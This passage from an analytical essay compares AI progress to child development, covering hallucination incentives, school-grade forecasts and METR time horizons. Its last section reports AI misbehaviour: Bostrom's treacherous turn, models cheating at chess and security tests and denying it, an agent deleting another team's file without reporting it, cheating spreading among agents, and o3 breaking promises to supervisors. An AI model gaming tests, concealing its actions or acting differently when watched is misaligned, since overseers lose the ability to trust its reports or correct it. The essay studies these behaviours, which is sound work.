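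Later training fixed other errors. Asked where someone's clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's, the original GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes," which is a poor answer but a plausible next sentence in a story. The newer version answered that they were at the dry cleaner's. Marcus identified this version as InstructGPT, a GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. The original model may have had the information it needed but not treated the text as a question.

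Written-out reasoning helped little with Sally's cow, but developers have since used reinforcement learning to make models much better at this kind of reasoning. On the mathematical and rule-following questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.1% of groups at a low reasoning setting and 97.5% at a high one. On questions about pictures, the same change raised its score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to misperceiving an image. Tools can help with images, as the code interpreter did on BabyVision, and web search can supply facts that a model lacks.

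In a comment under Alexander's 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, someone who is evidently Marcus says his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone wouldn't solve reasoning or hallucinations. The record partly supports him, because reasoning improved so much with new kinds of training. But developers didn't have to build in the symbolic models of the world that he favoured, unless a code interpreter counts as one.

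In a broader study of how often known flaws disappear, Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague collected 50 widely cited quirks of language models, published between late 2022 and late 2025, and tried the original prompts on 20 newer models. According to the Russian news report *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* (Gubailovsky, 2026), nearly half had practically vanished, after an average of about 16 months. Two years after publication, about 60% were still noticeable. Three had become stronger, including the tendency to flatter users. Widely cited flaws may disappear faster than obscure ones because developers know about them.

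A flaw such as flattery can grow as models advance if training rewards it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update praised even harmful ideas. The company said it had relied too heavily on users' immediate approval during training. More training of that kind would probably make the problem worse.

### Confident false statements

Hallucinations have been harder to remove than mistakes about trophies. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace them to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model can't learn birthdays the way it learns spelling, because nothing about a person's name reveals the date. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The share of facts that appear only once matters because it indicates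 how many other facts the text leaves out.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Developers who train for high scores therefore end up with models that guess.

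OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Counting only right answers puts o4-mini ahead by two points. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would put it behind, at −51 to the newer model's −4.

More generally, if a wrong answer loses *c* points and the model has probability *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

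Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in exams. People learn outside school that admitting uncertainty is valuable, but language models are always taking a test. The comparison identifies what developers reward as a cause of the bluffing, which implies that more capable models will keep bluffing until the rewards change. OpenAI notes that a small model can find it easier to recognise its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows some has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

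Recent results fit this explanation fairly well. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it doesn't get right. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, lists rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, which scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on a general index of ability. The rates don't simply fall as models become more capable.

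Error rates can fall sharply, however. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model's rate on an updated version of the benchmark is the lowest among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. If the definition is unchanged, a model that got half the questions right would answer about 2% of all questions falsely at that rate, compared with 43% at GPT-5.5's rate. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that factual errors fell from 53.6% to 16.7% in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.1 Terra, so about one response in six still contained an error at a low reasoning setting.

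The improvement may be general, but the evidence is weak. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of four families on a measure of whether they acknowledge the limits of their knowledge. All four newer models did better, by an average of 0.052. With only four pairs, all the differences would go the same way by chance one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴), so the result isn't statistically significant.

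Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. This rise is compatible with the Stanford finding that the newest models hardly ever invent references, because the number of cases also depends on how many lawyers use chatbots, which models they use and whether they check the citations before filing.

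## Forecasting by school grade

Alexander compared GPT-3 with one five-year-old. Two years later, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used levels of schooling to forecast AI progress in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, so this progress took four years. Aschenbrenner expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027, and called it "strikingly plausible" that models would then be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

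### Counting powers of ten

Aschenbrenner bases the forecast on what he calls effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. A new algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power counts as a tenfold increase in effective compute. He measured increases in powers of ten, which add up when the increases multiply.

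| Growth in powers of ten | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

The past figures for computing power come from Epoch AI, a research group, which estimated that training took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Progress in algorithms is harder to measure because companies keep it secret. Aschenbrenner relied partly on published research and partly on prices. For example, GPT-4 cost about as much to use at launch as GPT-3 had, although it was far better. To show how much five powers of ten is, he calculated that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company could train an equally good model in about a minute in 2027. (Three months is roughly 130,000 minutes.)

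He expected a further gain from "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using the abilities it already has. Developers can let a model reason step by step, give it tools, or train it to keep working on a problem for longer. He thought GPT-4 could usefully think for the equivalent of a few minutes of human time, and that later models might manage months. The total in the table excludes these gains because he found them the hardest to quantify.

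Aschenbrenner also warned that companies might run out of good training text, that the trends might break, and that unhobbling might produce only "expert chatbots" instead of colleagues. He described the error bars as large.

### What the labels add

Extrapolating trends in computing power and algorithms forecasts only what goes into a model. The scaling law described earlier can turn that into a forecast of prediction error, but knowing a model's prediction error isn't enough to determine whether it can do a researcher's job. Aschenbrenner used school grades to forecast ability. He reasoned that if growth of about five powers of ten in computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined took models from preschool to the end of high school, then five more should take them to the level of an expert.

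Aschenbrenner admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", and some of his wording is more modest than his labels. He said GPT-2's best writing is "what would have been impressive for a preschooler". A passable paragraph about the American Civil War would indeed be impressive from a preschooler, but that doesn't mean GPT-2 had a preschooler's abilities. Aschenbrenner noted that it could barely count to five. His forecast depends on the stronger claim about abilities, because an employer in 2027 will care about what a model can do, regardless of how impressive that would be in a child.

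School grades also have an order but no unit. Geologists use a scale of this kind for the hardness of minerals, on which topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. Diamond is about four times as hard as corundum, while corundum is only about twice as hard as topaz. You couldn't work that out from the numbers, which only rank minerals by which can scratch which. Similarly, we know that a high schooler is ahead of a preschooler and an expert is ahead of a high schooler, but we can't tell from the labels whether the two steps require the same increase in effective compute. The step from high schooler to expert could take a tenth as much as the step before it, or a thousand times as much.

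### Three grades for GPT-3

If school grades measured something definite, people who knew the models well should roughly agree on them. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, assigned grades in the same month as Aschenbrenner. Larsen (2024), in *GPT-5 will have ‘Ph.D.-level’ intelligence*, quotes her as saying that GPT-3 was "maybe toddler-level" and GPT-4 more like a smart high schooler, with PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" to follow. Asked when, she said "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used different grades when the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

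| Model | Murati, June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Altman, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | | Preschooler | |
| GPT-3 | Toddler | Elementary schooler | High school student |
| GPT-4 | Smart high schooler | Smart high schooler | College student |
| GPT-5 | PhD level for specific tasks (forecast) | | PhD-level expert |

Murati compared GPT-3 to a younger child than Aschenbrenner chose for GPT-2, a much weaker model. If a toddler is 2, an elementary schooler 8, a high schooler 16 and a college student 20, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 14 years of growing up in Murati's comparison, eight in Aschenbrenner's and four in Altman's. So "another jump like the last one" would mean something different to each of them, although they were all describing the same two models.

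Altman was describing what it felt like to talk to the models, and he may have been thinking of GPT-3.5, while Aschenbrenner specified that he meant "clunky old GPT-3". But if we have to interpret this much to reconcile the labels used by three people who had all worked at OpenAI, we shouldn't base a forecast on them.

### Objections to the high-school label

Kannegieter (2024) made the most detailed criticism of the labels in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare. Kannegieter pointed out that competent high schoolers can drive, do long sums accurately and deal with customers at a car dealership, while GPT-4 could not be trusted to do any of these. Few high schoolers could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which GPT-4 could do easily, but almost none would invent court cases for a legal brief. Putting people and models on one axis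 hides these differences. GPT-4's mental age of six on false-belief stories supports the same objection.

Another reviewer thought the high-school label was reasonable by some measures, but overstated GPT-4's ability to plan for the long term by about five orders of magnitude. One way to arrive at such a figure is to compare lengths of time. A high schooler can spend two years working towards a place at university, which is about 100,000 times as long as ten minutes. Aschenbrenner had suggested that AI was progressing three times as fast as a child, but the reviewer thought the pace was about the same. Yet the reviewer concluded that the overall forecast might not be far off, because Aschenbrenner might also have overestimated the gap between a smart high schooler and an assistant AI researcher. If the gap is smaller, slower progress could close it by about the same date.

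The labels also leave out learning. A preschooler who can't yet read will normally learn to, but GPT-2 did not develop into GPT-3, which was a separate model. Aschenbrenner's graph therefore shows the progress of an industry rather than the development of a single model.

Kannegieter went on to argue that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was unlikely, because language models couldn't reason, might run out of data and would keep hallucinating. To show that they couldn't reason, he cited ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power. Models have since proved new theorems, so the claim that they can't reason has not held up. His worry about hallucinations has held up better. Kannegieter was right that GPT-4 wasn't equivalent to a high schooler, but he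 underestimated how much later models would improve.

### A scale in hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in a unit that doesn't depend on childhood. Its staff give models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find out or estimate how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's original method amounts to fitting the curve

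p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *k* measures how quickly the model's success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%. If *k* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours should complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6¾ hours and 90% of tasks that take three hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

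This scale also has problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

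Even so, a forecast in hours can turn out to be wrong, and the error can be measured, which isn't possible for a claim that GPT-5 is at PhD level rather than master's level. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called the forecast much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so it isn't a clean test.

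### The forecast in December 2026

Aschenbrenner's window has a year left, but some of his smaller predictions have already come true. He expected models to overtake PhDs within a generation or two on GPQA, a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. In June 2024 the best model scored about 60%, and people with PhDs in the relevant subject about 80%. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%. That result also came well within the year and a half that Murati had predicted for PhD-level performance on specific tasks.

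In mathematics, AI has gone beyond the grade he forecast. The 3SUM proof described earlier is more than we expect of a new PhD graduate.

Aschenbrenner also expected models to work independently for weeks. The 27-hour horizon METR measured is most of a working week. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 350 hours by the end of 2027, or nearly nine weeks at 40 hours a week. That extrapolation applies only to tasks with checkable answers and a 50% success rate, but by that measure the trend is consistent with his forecast. In the surveys of AI researchers that Kannegieter cited, the chance of automating work like AI research reached 50% only by 2060, so Aschenbrenner has done much better than most of the field.

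The evidence is mixed on the central prediction, that models could do the work of an AI researcher. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, three months after the end of Aschenbrenner's forecast window.

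OpenAI's later figures show that the intern's abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after training. A human intern who could monitor a training run might not write good inference code either, but OpenAI's agents are supposed to be strongest at coding.

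Models have looked less capable in other tests of real work than on the benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these weaknesses may not last.

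Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between models' performance on benchmarks and on real work is large enough to undermine forecasts like this one. Naam used benchmark scores to estimate the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, then compared the estimates with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, which a benchmark would exclude. Even if that explained most of the gap, a company that planned its staffing around the benchmark estimates would expect too much of the models.

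Which of two models ranks higher can also depend on the subject. In Epoch AI's indices, which combine many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics, but its 164 for software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Progress also did not come in steps that resemble school grades. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that several companies had by then trained models at a much larger scale than GPT-4 and greatly expanded reinforcement learning, without any very large jumps in ability. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with a historical average of around 210. Steady doubling can still add up to an enormous change over four years, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but anyone who waited for a grade-sized jump before taking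 the trend seriously would have reacted too late.

### Past the PhD

Aschenbrenner wrote that AI was advancing at "roughly 3x the pace of child development". At that rate, if AI was at the level of an 18-year-old in 2023, it would reach 30 in 2027, a plausible age for an AI researcher, and 42 in 2031. But 42-year-olds aren't generally more capable than 30-year-olds, so the scale works only for the years when people are growing up. It has no grade for a model that is better than every expert, so someone who relies on it may assume that AI progress slows down near the top, as it does in people.

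A school grade also leaves out several ways in which a model differs from a person of the same ability, such as speed and breadth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't need 27 hours. A single model may also be good at both chemistry and contract law, while a person with a PhD in chemistry is usually no expert in contract law.

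Copying is probably the most important. It takes more than twenty years to bring up and educate each new researcher. A company that has trained one model can run as many copies as it has computers for, and every copy starts with everything the first one learned. In his next chapter, Aschenbrenner argues that hundreds of millions of copies could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. That argument depends on the number of copies, which the preschooler-to-PhD scale doesn't show. Running copies costs money, though. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day.

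School grades can therefore lead people to expect too much or too little of a model. Someone who hears "PhD-level" may expect the judgement and reliability of a person with a doctorate, and give the model work that it will get wrong. Within days of GPT-5's launch, users were sharing examples of it miscounting the letters in "blueberry". On hearing "intern", people may picture one inexperienced person who needs a few years to become useful, and overlook that the model can run as thousands of fast copies and that its successor could arrive within months.

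### How a label changes people's judgement

There is some experimental evidence that such descriptions affect how people judge an AI system. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe, Ranjay Krishna and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon asked 260 people to use what the participants believed was an AI assistant. The researchers varied the metaphor they used to describe it, such as a toddler or a trained professional. In every case a hidden person wrote the replies without knowing which description the user had read.

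People who had read a metaphor that suggested low competence later rated the assistant more highly, and were more willing to use it again, than people who had read one that suggested high competence. The first group had probably expected less. The assistant's ability was the same for both groups, so the difference came from the metaphor.

The study measured how people felt about an assistant they had just used. It doesn't show that calling a model a high schooler or a PhD changes anyone's forecast of what AI will do next, and no experiments seem to have tested this. The study also found that people who hadn't yet used an assistant were more interested in trying one whose description suggested high competence. That gives a company launching a new model a commercial reason to choose a high grade, even if some customers are disappointed later.

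## Misbehaviour as a phase

In a 2024 newsletter, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the deep-learning group Google Brain, described a trick his children tried during hide-and-seek (Ng, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*). His five-year-old daughter got her three-year-old brother to say she was in the bathroom while she hid in the closet. Ng heard her giggling instructions, and the boy overacted. This reminded Ng that most abilities, in people and in AI, develop slowly. If AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, he wrote, developers who keep testing their systems will have "plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

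Ng's argument implies that models' clumsy attempts to deceive people will come before skilled ones and give warning of them. This is more careful than calling AI misconduct a phase, because Ng doesn't say that the attempts will stop.

Ng admitted that analogies between human and machine learning can mislead, and he relied on Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that harsh scoring makes gradual progress look sudden.

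A successful lie is like the long sums in that argument, because every part has to be right. The liar has to invent a plausible story, keep it consistent with whatever the other person can check, and avoid giving it away later. If a lie takes ten such steps, raising the chance of managing each one from 70% to 95% raises the chance of managing all ten from about 3% to 60%. Ng would still get his warning, because at 70% nearly every attempt fails. But gradual progress in the underlying skills could take a model from usually failing to usually succeeding, and at the recent pace of AI progress that might not take long.

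### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued ten years earlier that the warning might never come. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical period in which driverless trucks and military drones sometimes kill people by mistake. As the systems get smarter, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a closed environment. It behaves better and better, so they release it, with disastrous results.

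Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn and describes two ways it could happen. A system with bad aims might cooperate while it is weak because misbehaving would get it shut down or changed. Or a system might have no hidden plan until it becomes clever enough to find a new way of reaching its goal. In his example, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years the only way to do this is to be useful and pleasant, but then the AI works out that it could put electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

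Ng replies to the first version that hiding bad aims takes skill, so the earliest systems to try it should do it badly. This reply doesn't work against the second version, in which the system has nothing to hide until it makes the discovery.

Invented numbers can illustrate why Bostrom thinks good conduct can be poor evidence of good aims. Suppose one system in ten has bad aims, and a system with good aims passes a safety test 99% of the time. If a system with bad aims passes only half the time, a pass lowers the chance that the system has bad aims from 10% to about 5%. If a system with bad aims knows how to behave during tests and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.6%.

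Taken too far, this reasoning would mean that no amount of good behaviour could count in an AI's favour, and a fear that no evidence could reduce isn't much use for making decisions. But good behaviour on a test is informative to the extent that a system with bad aims would fail that test.

A fall in the number of incidents can't settle the disagreement, because incidents also fall in Bostrom's story. We would need to compare a model's behaviour in otherwise identical situations where it does and doesn't expect someone to catch or penalise misconduct. If the difference stays small as models become more capable, ordinary testing will give the warning Ng expects, but if it grows, good test results will become weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

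### How children learn to lie

Psychologists usually study children's lies with a forbidden toy. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* describes the procedure. An experimenter tells a child not to look at a toy, then leaves the room or turns away. Many children peek. The experimenter then asks, "Did you peek?"

In 2002 Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee reported trying this with children aged three to seven. Most of the children peeked. About half of the three-year-olds who had peeked confessed, while most of the older ones lied. When asked what the toy might be, many children who had denied looking named it. Adults who watched videos couldn't pick out the liars from their expressions, but they could identify most of them from their answers.

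Avoiding that slip takes a fairly advanced understanding of other minds, because the child has to work out what the experimenter would expect an honest child to know. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* reviews studies that link telling a lie to passing false-belief tests like those used on language models, and link keeping the lie consistent to a harder skill, understanding beliefs about other people's beliefs. In one study, though, preschoolers who understood other minds better were less likely to cheat at a guessing game in the first place.

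Lying also takes self-control, since the child has to hold back the true answer. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of nearly four. Self-control predicted how their lying developed, as did understanding that people want different things and that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it. Understanding false beliefs did not predict it, so the evidence on that skill is mixed.

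The links between ability and lying are also weak. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* cites an analysis of 47 papers, covering 5,099 people aged 2 to 19, in which lying had a correlation of only 0.13 with executive function, the group of mental skills that includes self-control. Executive function therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in lying (0.13² ≈ 0.017). Ability makes lying possible but is a poor predictor of which children will lie.

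Children don't simply grow out of lying, either. In 2015 Evelyne Debey and colleagues reported that, among about a thousand museum visitors aged 6 to 77, the number of lies people said they told rose through childhood, peaked in adolescence and fell in adulthood. Young adults were the best at lying, so a lack of skill can't explain the later fall. More likely, people come to value honesty, or learn that others stop trusting a liar.

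Socialisation can also go wrong. In 2011 Talwar and Lee compared three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools, one of which used harsh physical punishment. Children at the harsh school were more likely to lie about peeking and better at keeping up the lie. The researchers hadn't assigned children to the schools, so other differences between the families may have contributed.

Read carefully, the comparison with children implies that AI systems will get better at deception as their abilities grow, and that they will deceive less often only if something restrains them, as social life restrains most adults. When people call misconduct a phase, they usually mean nearly the opposite, that it will go away as the child grows up.

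### Cheating across generations of models

Researchers have counted reward hacking more than any other kind of misconduct. In reward hacking, a model scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a serious example. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

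In a test by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, cheating rose rather than declined between an older OpenAI model and a newer, more capable one. Palisade had models play chess against a much stronger program. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* gives Palisade's rates of cheating as 36% for a version of OpenAI's o1-preview and 88% for the later o3. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7, Anthropic models from roughly the same period, didn't cheat in the same version of the test.

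The kind of training probably explains part of the difference. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check. DeepSeek-V3 took them 0.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9%. Both come from the same base model, but the rest of R1-Zero's training was reinforcement learning alone. If a shortcut earns a high score, more reinforcement learning can make a model take it more often.

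Even models that almost never cheated on the benchmark's ordinary tasks cheated more on harder versions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that later training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. In that case, a more capable model would cheat less on today's tasks because it can do more of them honestly, but it might cheat again on tasks at the edge of its ability. Someone who tested it only on today's tasks would wrongly think it had outgrown cheating.

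Two studies published in July 2026 found that cheating was still widespread in cybersecurity tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models. When models were given no instruction about cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it, and only one model never cheated. Explicit warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

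The other study came close to repeating the forbidden-toy experiment. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and then asked them whether they had cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five had and most did not admit it. These denials may not all be lies as a child's is, though the result is much the same for someone relying on the answer. A child who peeked a minute ago remembers it, while a model may produce a false account of its own work in the same way as it produces a false birthday.

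### Rates in December 2026

The most recent comparison is more encouraging. The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models for reward hacking and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model worked through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each version. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

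| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Models of the same age cheat at very different rates, which we wouldn't expect if cheating were a phase in the development of AI. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon all date from one week in November, and the models' cheating rates range from 0.8% to 18.6%. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, so the developer's choices seem to matter more than the model's age.

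Google's two Gemini 4 models cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI has evidently also made progress since o3, though we can't compare the 88% rate at chess with the 0.8% rate on Gray Swan's scenarios, because the two tests involved different temptations.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's rate of misbehaviour also depends on the other agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

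Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted had a larger effect. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the shared record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated.

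Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, much as people break rules more readily when others have done so without consequences. Agents can also learn a working method from the record, which may be why many copied even a rejected cheat. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the system had.

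In networks of 256 agents where each could see six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

The models' weights didn't change during any of this, so the agents hadn't acquired a bad habit the way a child might from classmates. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The same model can look almost honest or almost entirely dishonest depending on what it has just read, which makes it hard to say what stage it has reached.

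The experiments give little support to the idea that newer models are simply better behaved. When shown no accepted cheats, the old GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and gpt-5.6-luna 44%. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated. When shown a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study ranked the two companies in the opposite order, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

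Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. So the results show how easily cheating can spread once it starts, but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

### Fewer cheats, or fewer that anyone notices?

The measured rate of cheating is the true rate multiplied by the share of cheats that the test catches. If the measured rate falls from 9% to 0.9%, the true rate may have fallen from 10% to 1% while the test kept catching 90% of cheats. Or the true rate may still be 10%, with the test now catching only 9% of cheats.

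Poor detection probably doesn't explain most of the gap on Gray Swan's test. The test would have to miss at least nine in ten of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheats for Astra to be cheating as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and almost 99 in 100 for it to match Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't have trained their models on them. Claude Opus 5.5's reports of the faulty test are better evidence than an absence of detected cheating, because an observer can see a report.

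It is harder to rule out that a model behaves well because it recognises a test, or because it has learned what graders like. Evaluators might then catch every cheat in the test, yet the model could still cheat much more often elsewhere. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that small cheats are a sign of worse ones where the stakes are higher. That seems reasonable, but a model that never cheats on small tasks may still be unsafe with large ones.

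Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have come closest to making the observation that would separate Ng's view from Bostrom's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes the grader rewards. The two usually coincide, so watching the model isn't enough. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

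Researchers tested saved copies of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. Earlier in the run, the model broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

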